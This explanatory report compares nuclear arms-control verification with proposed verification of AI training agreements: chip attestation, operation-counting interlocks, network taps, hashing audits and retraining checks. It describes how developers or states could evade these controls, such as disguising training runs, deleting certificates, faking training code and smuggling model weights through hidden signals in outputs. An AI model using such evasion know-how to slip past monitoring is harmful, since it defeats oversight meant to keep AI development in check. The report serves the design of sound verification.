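2. They placed radiation detectors on the railcar, both inside and outside the permitted area.
3. The inspectors had to tell them before switching on the machine, and the Soviets could measure the beam with their own equipment.
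4. Both sides read the detectors afterwards. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, then scan again.

The two sides disagreed over the X-ray machine as soon as it was ready. In February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the officials also worried about the effect on the missile's solid fuel and about "what design details it might reveal".

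On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides kept watch over it in an inspection building until 9 March, when the Soviets opened the canister and the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages. That railcar and two others left unscanned that day. According to the history at FAS, the US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both sides spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on changes to the procedures, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month.

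The Soviets had refused to let a missile be X-rayed but let foreigners look at it directly. This makes sense if they were mainly worried about revealing the inside of the missile, or about giving American analysts a recording to study later. Inspectors got much less information from a glance by flashlight. A state might likewise let an inspector walk through a data centre but refuse to hand over a detailed power log.

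Better equipment also probably let the Americans collect more, though the treaty gave both sides similar rights. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk used 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured vehicles, while the Soviets at Magna had four cameras and a long striped pole.

### Letting inspectors check without letting them watch

The X-ray rules are an example of managed access. The same agreement contains simpler examples, some of which could be useful in a data centre.

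When inspectors wanted to check the declared size and weight of an SS-20, the Soviets had to take the missile apart, but the inspectors weren't allowed to watch. They first searched the enclosed work area for anything that could distort the measurements, then watched the fence while the Soviets worked inside. Afterwards, they measured and weighed the stages. In an AI equivalent, inspectors might check a room of chips, leave while the operator loads secret code, and watch the doors and cables until the job is done. Cables are harder to watch than a fence because data can cross them unseen.

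Under another rule, the host disclosed information in stages. If a container was too small to hold a banned missile, the inspectors had no reason to look inside. If it was big enough, the host could refuse to open it and let them weigh it instead. The host had to open it only if it weighed at least 97% as much as the missile. Under an AI agreement, a state could similarly disclose a site's power use first, chip telemetry if the power use looked suspicious, and details of the workload only if doubts remained.

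States were more willing to show weapons they were about to destroy. In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie, who led the American inspection agency, says inspectors had complete access to the missiles in their canisters at the first destruction of a Soviet missile under the treaty. But the treaty still protected the most sensitive parts by letting each side remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying the rest.

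### Recordings of missile tests

A missile on a test flight transmits measurements called telemetry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, these show, among other things, the missile's launch weight, how much it can carry (its throw-weight), how long its fuel burns, and how many times it manoeuvres to release warheads.

In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the two sides promised not to hide telemetry if doing so would impede verification. They never specified which data that meant, so the testing country decided what to encrypt. For almost all tests, the START treaty of 1991 banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and capsules that carried the data back to the ground. It also required each side to give the other its tapes and the information needed to interpret them.

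Even gaps in the recordings could reveal information. The State Department's *Telemetry Protocol* (2002) required a state to identify any periods without a recording and, where possible, explain them. Metering records for AI chips would probably need a similar rule, because a gap could come from a broken sensor or a hidden training run. But an honest explanation might reveal to the rival which equipment keeps failing.

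START required all this because it limited throw-weight and the number of warheads on each type of missile. Its successor, New START, signed in 2010, didn't limit throw-weight or count warheads from flight tests. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States no longer needed telemetry to verify compliance. American negotiators still asked for it, and the intelligence community had found it useful under START.

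Russia resisted because it was testing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so equal rules would have exposed more about Russia. As a compromise, each side agreed to share data from the same number of launches, up to five a year, with no general ban on encryption.

The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) argued, while the talks were still under way, that "enhancing collection per se is not a legitimate rationale" for a verification rule. Each rule should help to check a particular limit. By that standard, an agreement that limits FLOP could require a licence request to state the total FLOP, but requiring the names of key personnel would be harder to justify.

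Sharing an equal number of tests would be a poor model for mutual approval. If the United States planned 20 runs above the threshold and China planned five, an equal exchange would leave 15 American runs unexamined. China presumably wouldn't accept that, so the side planning more runs would have to disclose more. Russia complained about the same imbalance in sharing telemetry.

### What the inspectors picked up along the way

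START had 12 types of on-site inspection, officially meant to confirm information the parties already had. But the Congressional Research Service reports that inspectors also gathered useful information about weapons, facilities and procedures not directly connected to the treaty's limits. It also argues that this openness helped ease suspicion, so the extra exposure was not purely a disadvantage.

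Both sides also kept their data after START expired in December 2009, and it stays useful for as long as the weapons remain in service. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The two countries then failed to renew the treaty before it expired in 2026, and neither can take back what it showed the other while relations were better.

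It is hard to say how much damage such exposure did, because a government that learned something valuable from an inspection would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, but this refers to violations the systems missed, not secrets they leaked.

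### Proving that a warhead is real

Most of these inspections involved counting and measuring missiles. A treaty that limited stored warheads would be harder to verify, because inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead. They could do this by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Laboratories have worked on them since at least the 1990s, but no arms control treaty has relied on one to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

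Much of the difficulty lies in the electronics, because both sides have to trust the same box to measure the warhead. The warhead's owner fears that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to show a green light. If either side builds it, the other will suspect a hidden function. They can examine it together, but a modern chip is too complicated for anyone to check every part, and whoever has the box alone for a night could alter it. Once it has measured a real warhead, the owner may also refuse to let the inspector take it away for testing, in case it contains secrets.

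The INF negotiators faced a mild version of this problem with radiation detectors. The inspecting side had to bring three identical devices, and the host chose one to buy. The host then had 30 days to decide whether to allow the other two, which it could partly take apart while the inspectors watched. The approved detectors stayed in the host country, in the inspectors' tamper-proof containers, inside a storeroom that took a key from each side to open. Rigging only one or two devices would have been risky, because the inspecting side couldn't know which one the host would pick. The method is sensible, but it gives much less assurance when a flaw could be hidden inside a chip.

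In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. Their method compares a suspect warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Neutrons pass through the object and reach a set of detectors behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another. Those numbers are secret, so the owner loads the detectors in advance with counts of 700 and 300. After the test, both read about 1,000. Every genuine warhead gives the same result, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads about 1,150 and the inspector can identify the fake.

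The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner prepares one set of detectors for the genuine warhead and one for the suspect one, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. A cheating owner would have a 50% chance of being caught each time, and about a 3% chance of escaping detection over five rounds.

The detectors can be simple enough to work without electronics, which makes them much easier to trust. But the inspector needs to be sure that the reference warhead is genuine, and a mismatch can reveal something about the design, even if it occurs only because someone placed the warhead at a slightly wrong angle.

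### When commercial secrets get in the way

The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed way of verifying compliance because of concerns about proprietary information. Daley illustrates the difficulty with a fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and which may sit in a plant containing valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Data centres similarly mix civilian and military work.

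Daley adds that the negotiations failed because of disputes over biodefence and export controls, as well as secrecy. The chemical industry has trade secrets too, yet the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to any of its 193 member states. Commercial secrecy therefore makes inspection harder to accept but doesn't rule it out.

### How far the comparison goes

AI chips fit the nuclear precedents better than training runs do. Chips are countable objects that can carry serial numbers, as missiles did under START. A missile's design stays much the same for years, so inspectors can measure it once and check later examples against that measurement. A training run is a process, and the next one may use different code, data and methods, so there may be no agreed "genuine" run to compare it with.

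Telemetry is perhaps the best precedent for metering records, because it also recorded a process, and the rival could copy, store and reanalyse the recording. It showed what a missile could do but not how to build one. Metering records would mostly be similar, but a licence request that included training code would reveal much more, because it would show how the model is made.

Politics may also have been easier in the nuclear case. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose. START came first with 58.69, New START scored 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74. The researchers attribute the high scores to political symmetry, because each superpower had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks. Some nuclear treaties also rested partly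 on each side's acceptance of parity, and Daley doubts that AI offers the same foundation.

A joint secretariat that kept each side's secrets from the other would also be unusual. *Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements. Independent bodies are much more common in agreements with many members.

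Under mutual approval, every large training run would wait for the rival's consent. The biggest difference from these treaties is that none of them required one side to get the other's consent for its activities. The parties agreed on limits in advance and were then free to act within them. Under START, a state had to give at least 24 hours' notice before relocating a mobile missile, but it did not have to wait for an answer. The closest any of the treaties came to a veto may have been at Votkinsk, where an American demand for a scan delayed a single Soviet missile for eight days, and foreign ministers and a special delegation had to settle the matter.

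Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was arguably more sensitive than the address of a data centre. The strongest nuclear verification systems also grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But this optimism depends on developing secure ways to inspect AI chips without revealing the workload.

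## Can security features in AI chips prove compliance without showing the workload?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove remotely which software it is running. Google already uses such features to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres, according to CNAS. A state could use them to show that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing its code, data or weights. The chip would work much like the information barriers for nuclear warheads, and both states would again have to trust the device's hardware and software.

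### How a chip proves what it is running

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe the basic procedure. With two details that matter between rivals, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip. The chip can sign messages with the key, but the chip's owner can't read it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate stating that signatures made with this key come from a genuine chip.
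2. As the chip starts up, it takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of system software before running it. This is measured boot. Secure boot goes further and refuses to run software that an approved party hasn't signed.
3. The rival sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprints, so the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software both sides agreed on.

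The rival must have read the agreed software, because it can learn nothing from the fingerprint of a program it doesn't know. The two states would therefore probably agree on a small monitoring program, and the state training the AI would run its secret training code under it. Both would need to study the monitor closely. As Shiina and colleagues point out, attestation shows which program is running but doesn't stop that program from sending data over a network.

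### What today's chips can do

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that hides data from the machine's operator and can attest to the code it runs. Intel and AMD build them into the general-purpose processors that manage servers. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the feature in its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of AI chips. Huawei has also built or announced a version, according to Baker and colleagues, so the technique isn't limited to American chips.

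Covering a whole training run is harder than covering one chip. In April 2025 Nvidia's early release worked only within a single server. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts the links between 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia says the rack is in full production. In June, a talk at the CC Summit (2026) still called it a challenge to attest dozens of chips and switches as one system. Half a million chips would fill about 6,900 of these racks.

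### What the rival would read

If the two governments have agreed on a limit of 5×10^27 FLOP, then after the illustrative run the cluster might produce a signed statement such as "This cluster performed fewer than 5×10^27 operations under licence 17."

| | What the statement discloses | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The total was below 5×10^27 FLOP | The actual total, 3.1×10^27 |
| Chips | The manufacturer and probably the type, from the certificate | How many there were, and their 40% utilisation |
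| Timing | When the cluster signed the statement | The start date, the 90-day length and any breakdowns |
| Workload | The fingerprint of the agreed monitoring program | The training code, the data and the model's design |

The statement could replace much of the metering record, but it can't hide what the licence request already disclosed. If the developing state has declared 3.1×10^27 FLOP and 500,000 chips, hiding those numbers later achieves little. The rival can also learn about the run from the limit. If the state requested that limit for this run, it is a fair guide to the run's size. If the limit applies to every run, the rival learns only that this run was smaller.

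The table also holds only if one statement can cover the whole cluster. If each chip sent the rival its own report, the rival could count the chips.

### Counting operations across many chips

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two ways a developer could cheat an ordinary count. It could claim that 80% of its chips were serving users when all of them were training one model, or it could present one long run as several unrelated shorter ones.

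The proposed solution is to follow the data. All data entering or leaving an AI chip would pass through a device called an interlock, perhaps a modified network card. Each interlock would keep a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data its own chip now holds, along with the number of operations each chip had performed:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
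2. The interlock creates a new ID for the session, sets its count to zero and starts counting its own chip's operations.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire list.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own list. Where a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping a list with a separate count for each chip avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, which already includes A's work, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the list, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips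 exchange during training.

A developer might still train a model up to the limit, save it, and load it, disguised as ordinary data, into a "new" run. To prevent this, the interlock would record a fingerprint of all incoming data except small amounts. An auditor could either inspect the data behind the fingerprint or just confirm having seen that fingerprint several months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 in stages. Waiting is slower than inspection but protects secrets better, because the auditor never sees the data.

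The list is also sensitive. In the published design, data leaving the cluster can carry a certificate with the detailed list, so that later counts don't include the same work twice. For the illustrative run, the list would have 500,000 entries averaging 6.2×10^21 operations each. A rival that received the certificate would learn the number of chips and, if it knew the run's length, their utilisation. To prevent this, the interlock would have to keep the list inside the developing state's systems and tell the rival only that the total was below the limit.

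The scheme is still a sketch, and it assumes that each interlock can count its own chip's operations accurately. The interlock might use the chip's own counters, read the instructions the chip receives, or estimate from power use. The first two methods require some trust in the chip, and power use gives only a rough count, as the work on metering showed. The count could also miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training data.

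### Certificates for more than size

An agreement might restrict the data or methods used in training as well as the number of operations. The on-chip layer that Baker and colleagues propose is meant to check compliance with such rules. It would use secure boot to keep approved system software on the chips, and that software would sign "workload certificates" recording how a model was made.

When the developer loads a job, it would declare whether the job is training or serving, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software would then compare the declaration with what the chips do. It could check for signs of training, such as the regular exchanges in which chips combine their corrections to the weights. Checking only the cluster's output wouldn't be enough, because the developer could disguise a model's weights as something harmless.

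A developer might also secretly add unmonitored chips to the cluster, so compliant chips would first check that neighbouring chips were running the same software. Or the developer could run a forbidden job and delete its certificate. To expose the deletion, the chips could keep a permanent count of the certificates they had issued, which would disclose only the number of jobs. The state could instead show that its certificates account for all the computing its chips could have done, but the rival would then learn much more about the scale of the state's computing.

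A trusted execution environment could also let the rival test a finished model without receiving its weights. The developing state would supply the encrypted model, the rival would supply encrypted test questions, and a program that both had examined would run the test and report whether the model passed. The developing state couldn't see the questions and prepare for them, and the program would let the rival's tests run the model without reading the weights directly. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools.

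Such a test reveals very little information. A thousand pass-or-fail answers come to 1,000 bits, while the illustrative model's weights take up about 40 trillion bits. But even a few bits can be valuable, because if the model failed a test for helping to design weapons, the rival would learn something important about what it can do.

The attraction of the on-chip layer is that it can examine code and data directly, whereas outside sensors have to infer what a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues nevertheless list several unsolved problems:

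- Checking declarations: the system software must identify the real code, weights and data even if the developer has deliberately obscured them.
- Checking the hardware: inspectors need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.
- Hardening the chip: somebody has to develop thoroughly tested versions of secure boot, trusted execution and tamper-proofing.
- Adoption: chip companies then have to put these features into their leading products, even if they reduce performance or delay a release.

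Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Companies can fix some flaws with an update, but they usually have to replace the chip if the flaw is in the physical circuit. Replacing the half million chips in the illustrative run would cost $15 billion at $30,000 each.

### Whose chip is it?

The most serious objection is that both states have to trust a chip that one of them or its ally will usually have designed or made. Nvidia is American and its AI chips are manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC, while Huawei is Chinese. Attestation depends heavily on the manufacturer, whose certificate is the rival's evidence that a genuine chip signed the report. A manufacturer secretly working for its government could certify a fake chip that signs whatever the government wants.

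| Whose run it is | Chips | Who checks | What one side would fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Nvidia | China | China: the chips send false reports |
| Chinese | Nvidia | United States | China: the chips leak its secrets or shut down on command |
| Chinese | Huawei | United States | The United States: the chips send false reports |

A compromised chip could therefore deceive the authorizing state or leak the developing state's secrets to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that stealing data might take only one compromised device, while getting around restrictions might take thousands or millions.

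This difference affects how much random inspection can help. If the developing state had tampered with 5,000 of its 500,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a spy had altered a single chip, the same inspection would have a 0.06% chance of finding it. A flaw in the original design would be in every chip, but inspectors would have to recognise it.

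Stolen data needs a way out of the cluster, so the developing state could make leaks harder by disconnecting the cluster from the internet and strictly limiting the size and content of each attestation report. These measures would not prevent sabotage, however, because a chip could hold a hidden timer that makes it fail or introduce subtle errors.

The developing state also has the chips in its own buildings. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers showed in 2025 that physical attacks can defeat commercial trusted execution environments, including those of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks are outside the scope of its product's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) takes the same position and says the company does not plan to provide a fix. That may be reasonable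 for ordinary cloud customers, who can usually rely on the cloud company to guard the building, but under mutual approval the state guarding the building is the one with a reason to attack the chips.

### Beijing's complaint about back doors

A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such back doors. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and provide supporting documents.

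The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Later events have probably made the suspicion harder to dismiss. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports US congressman Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia representatives told him the company could implement the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act. On 2 December, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* reported that Nvidia would require tracking for certain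 foreign customers.

Verification could require some of the same functions that the Chinese regulator complained about, since a chip might have to report its location or stop working when its licence expires. These would be less alarming if China had agreed to them and could examine everything the chip sent, but China would still have to be confident that the chip had no other functions.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests publishing the security processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, which would help somewhat. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree. But a state that takes part in the design could introduce a subtle weakness, which the paper says may be very hard to rule out.

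Examining a whole AI chip is harder still. Baker and colleagues describe removing its layers one by one, possibly up to 100 of them, and scanning each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, and the manufacturer would have to disclose enough of its design for inspectors to know what they should find. A small security device separate from the AI chip would be much easier to examine.

### What could be deployed now

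An agreement signed in early 2027 could start with attestation on chips that data centres already have. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as relatively quick to deploy, but it would remain vulnerable to physical attacks. Cameras, tamper-evident seals and intelligence work could make cheating riskier. The simplest version, which would be available soonest, would also expose the most about the workload, because human auditors would check detailed logs signed by the chips. Hiding those details from the auditors would require software that checks the logs automatically.

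Updating the firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could add further controls without new hardware. But many chips accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so the two states would need the manufacturer's help.

Add-on devices such as interlocks might be ready in two to four years if they are easy to integrate. Building the features into new AI chips would take longer. Manufacturers might need one to four years to redesign their chips, and the older chips would remain useful for leading projects for roughly another three to four years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between about August 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's January 2024 estimate of 18 months to four years covered only the engineering work. China would also need the features in Huawei's chips, or an add-on device compatible with those chips, because American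 export controls limit its access to Nvidia's newest products.

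## Can compliance be proved without a chip that both sides trust?

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends giving up on a chip that both states trust. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing only the impurities that control its transistors. This adds no circuits, and an electron microscope would almost certainly miss it. In a 2026 working paper, Cankaya proposes that each state instead rely on its own computers to check the other's. The equipment goes around the AI chips, so states could add it to existing data centres.

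### From network traffic to a verdict

The plan draws a boundary around a group of AI servers and records everything that crosses it. If a user sends a question to an AI model, the process works like this:

1. A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving the servers. It turns each batch of data into a hash, the short fingerprint used as a commitment.
2. The tap sends the hashes to both states. The developing state keeps the original data.
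3. Days or months later, the authorizing state picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the developing state to account for them.
4. The developing state supplies the original data to a sealed auditing facility on its own soil, along with the model and a record of how the chips did the work.
5. Each state has a computer in the facility. The computers hash the data again to confirm that it matches the tap's record, then repeat the work and compare the results.
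6. They check whether the work was allowed, for example whether it was training and whether the model was on an agreed list.
7. A verdict leaves the facility only if the computers agree.

Cankaya recommends using at least three computers, with the third coming from a party that both states accept. They should use different parts and software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

The state developing the AI can't practically find different data that produces the same hash, so it can't wait for a challenge and then invent an innocent record. If it can't produce matching data, it fails the challenge. If the data matches but repeating the work gives a different answer, the state may have lied about what its chips were doing, or a machine may have malfunctioned.

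After a clean audit, the authorizing state might receive only the list of hashes it had challenged. The developing state could also label groups of hashes, for example as part of an answer or a file download. Labels would help the authorizing state choose its challenges, but they would also show it what kinds of work the servers do.

The same process could check whether a training run stayed within a size limit. For the illustrative run, the developing state could privately record how many operations each part took. The facility would check a sample of those entries and report only that the total was below 5×10^27 FLOP. Cankaya doubts that totals alone would be enough for most agreements, because it is hard to tell from a total whether a state is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. The plan therefore records individual pieces of work.

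### How each side checks the other's devices

The authorizing state relies on a tap that sits in the developing state's building, so it worries that the developing state will change the hashes before they leave. The developing state worries that the tap will send out secrets along with the hashes.

A fibre splitter solves much of this problem. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light travelling along one also enters the other. The developing state uses it to get an exact copy of everything the tap sends. It then calculates the hashes from its own data and checks that the tap sent nothing else. A splitter contains no electronics, so inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope.

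Challenges enter the auditing facility through a one-way fibre link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. The developing state can also monitor the fibre for light travelling out of the facility.

Before hashes and verdicts leave, they pass through the developing state's own equipment, which removes signals hidden in their timing. Another splitter sends a copy of the result back to the authorizing state's device, which can confirm that nobody altered the message. Unlike an information barrier for warheads, the system has no single electronic box that both sides must trust.

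Repeating AI work takes powerful chips, and the two states might not fully trust those either. Cankaya suggests that each state control them with a much simpler computer that it can check thoroughly. The simple computer gives the powerful chips the inputs but withholds the answer that the state developing the AI claimed. A rigged chip couldn't copy that answer, so it would have to do the work.

### Why a small sample can deter cheating

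The plan assumes a covert adversary, meaning a state that wants to cheat but only if it can avoid getting caught. It has to escape detection every time. Cankaya argues that it will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, is greater than its expected gain.

If a share *p* of the records is false and the authorizing state checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

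1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the developing state diverts 1% of the illustrative run's computing to a banned project and falsifies the matching 1% of its records. The project would get about 3.1×10^25 FLOP. As with random inspections of chips, checking 300 records at random would give about a 95% chance of finding a false one.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
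|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly matters, so a bigger data centre doesn't need more checks. The chance of catching a violation also grows as the run continues. With 100 checks a day, the authorizing state would have about a 10% chance of catching the smaller violation on the first day and a 99.99% chance by the end of the 90-day run.

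These figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it. Sampling is also much less likely to catch brief violations. If only one record in a million were false, the same 9,000 checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. The method therefore suits a ban on large training runs better than a ban on asking a model for help with a weapon, where a single answer could matter.

A state could also do hidden work that never crosses the boundary and so leaves no record at the tap. One defence is to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time. Another is to fill the chips' memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at short notice. If the chips return the right data quickly, their memory has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage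 drives would take hours. The chips couldn't do their normal work in the meantime.

### Recording what leaves a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a tap on the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the contents of the traffic and rewrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal.

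For example, a computer opening an internet connection usually picks a port number fairly freely. It could send one secret bit by choosing between 5000 and 5001. The device replaces the number with a random one, but a state that controlled the random numbers could hide messages in them. Each state therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

The design has to prevent the rival from guessing the text behind a hash. If a hash covered a single word, the rival could hash every word in the dictionary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could identify a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

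Storage looks affordable. By one estimate, a year's hashes for 100,000 chips serving users would take up 200 petabytes, and the original data about 1,260. Hard drives for the original data would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the estimated cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately cautious and assumes a very wasteful data format, so the real figure could be much lower.

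Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues tested the idea in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. This gap is less worrying than it sounds, because other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

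The design covers only external links, so it wouldn't stop a state from secretly training a model inside the data centre. But it should make the model hard to get out.

The biggest remaining gap is in the answers that AI models give to users. If the auditing facility accepts answers that are nearly right, the developing state can hide information in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues put the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 busy chips could together smuggle out 40 megabits per second, enough to move out a one-terabyte model in less than three days and the illustrative five-terabyte model in less than twelve.

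### Can a computer repeat the work exactly?

The facility could close that gap by repeating the work exactly. This is difficult because AI chips round off their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Two computers can therefore run the same calculation correctly and get slightly different results.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this variation is predictable. Results matched to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the number of requests handled at once all stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few programs in which the chip adds the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish. Developers can avoid such programs.

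Of these conditions, only the number of requests handled at once keeps changing while a model serves users. Recording it adds one number per pass through the model.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. A state could use a program like this to check work done on chips it doesn't own. The state would still need a version for Huawei's chips, and the current program isn't built for speed.

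These experiments covered inference only. Training is probably harder to repeat exactly because it adds a backward pass and constant data exchange among all the chips. When a chip fails during a run, the developer may also divide the work differently, and the facility would need a record of every such change.

### Retraining from saved checkpoints

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it is several years old. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three parts:

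- On the chip: built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory.
- At the data centre: the developer keeps a transcript of each run, including the data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.
- In the supply chain: governments track chips so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot of the model's weights, the developer would have to supply a matching training transcript, and the two sides would retrain part of the model to confirm that the transcript produces those weights. Shavit also assumed a covert adversary. But the system depended on security features in the chips, which Cankaya's taps are meant to make unnecessary.

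Scher and Thiergart say that retraining can verify practically every property of a run, including the model's design, settings and data. This works because the developer hands the entire transcript to a data centre that both sides trust. The transcript would contain almost everything a rival could want to steal, so the data centre would need to be very secure.

A developer could also try to fool the check with fake training code. Baker and colleagues describe code that skips training and replaces the weights with ones the developer prepared earlier and hid in the "data". Rerunning this code would give the expected result every time, so the facility must examine the code as well as run it.

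One way to handle rounding is to accept a close match. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking research on neural networks, hashes the checkpoints at the start and end of each short segment of training. It then picks segments using a random number generated after the researcher has committed to those hashes. A second researcher retrains those segments and compares how far the result is from the committed weights with how far the weights moved during the segment. Accepting a close match could let small changes through.

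Scale is a more serious problem for a frontier model. Repeating one hour of the illustrative run would take 500,000 chip-hours. Cankaya suggests that the auditing facility could be as small as three server racks. If each rack held 72 chips as fast as the originals, repeating that hour would take more than three months.

The facility would therefore have to check much shorter pieces. If one iteration took 10 seconds on the cluster, the three racks could repeat it in about six and a half hours. To repeat 100 iterations a day, each computer in the facility would need about 5,800 chips. Three computers would need 17,400, or 3.5% of the cluster's total.

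Checking one chip's share of an iteration would take less computation, but it requires taps on the links between chips as well as at the edge of the cluster. Cankaya notes that these links carry far more data, so a tap would probably have to sample the light at random. Engineers are still studying whether passive splitters work well enough at those speeds.

### Proving training with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the auditing facility unnecessary, because the authorizing state would no longer need a device that handles the secret data. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they require less computation.

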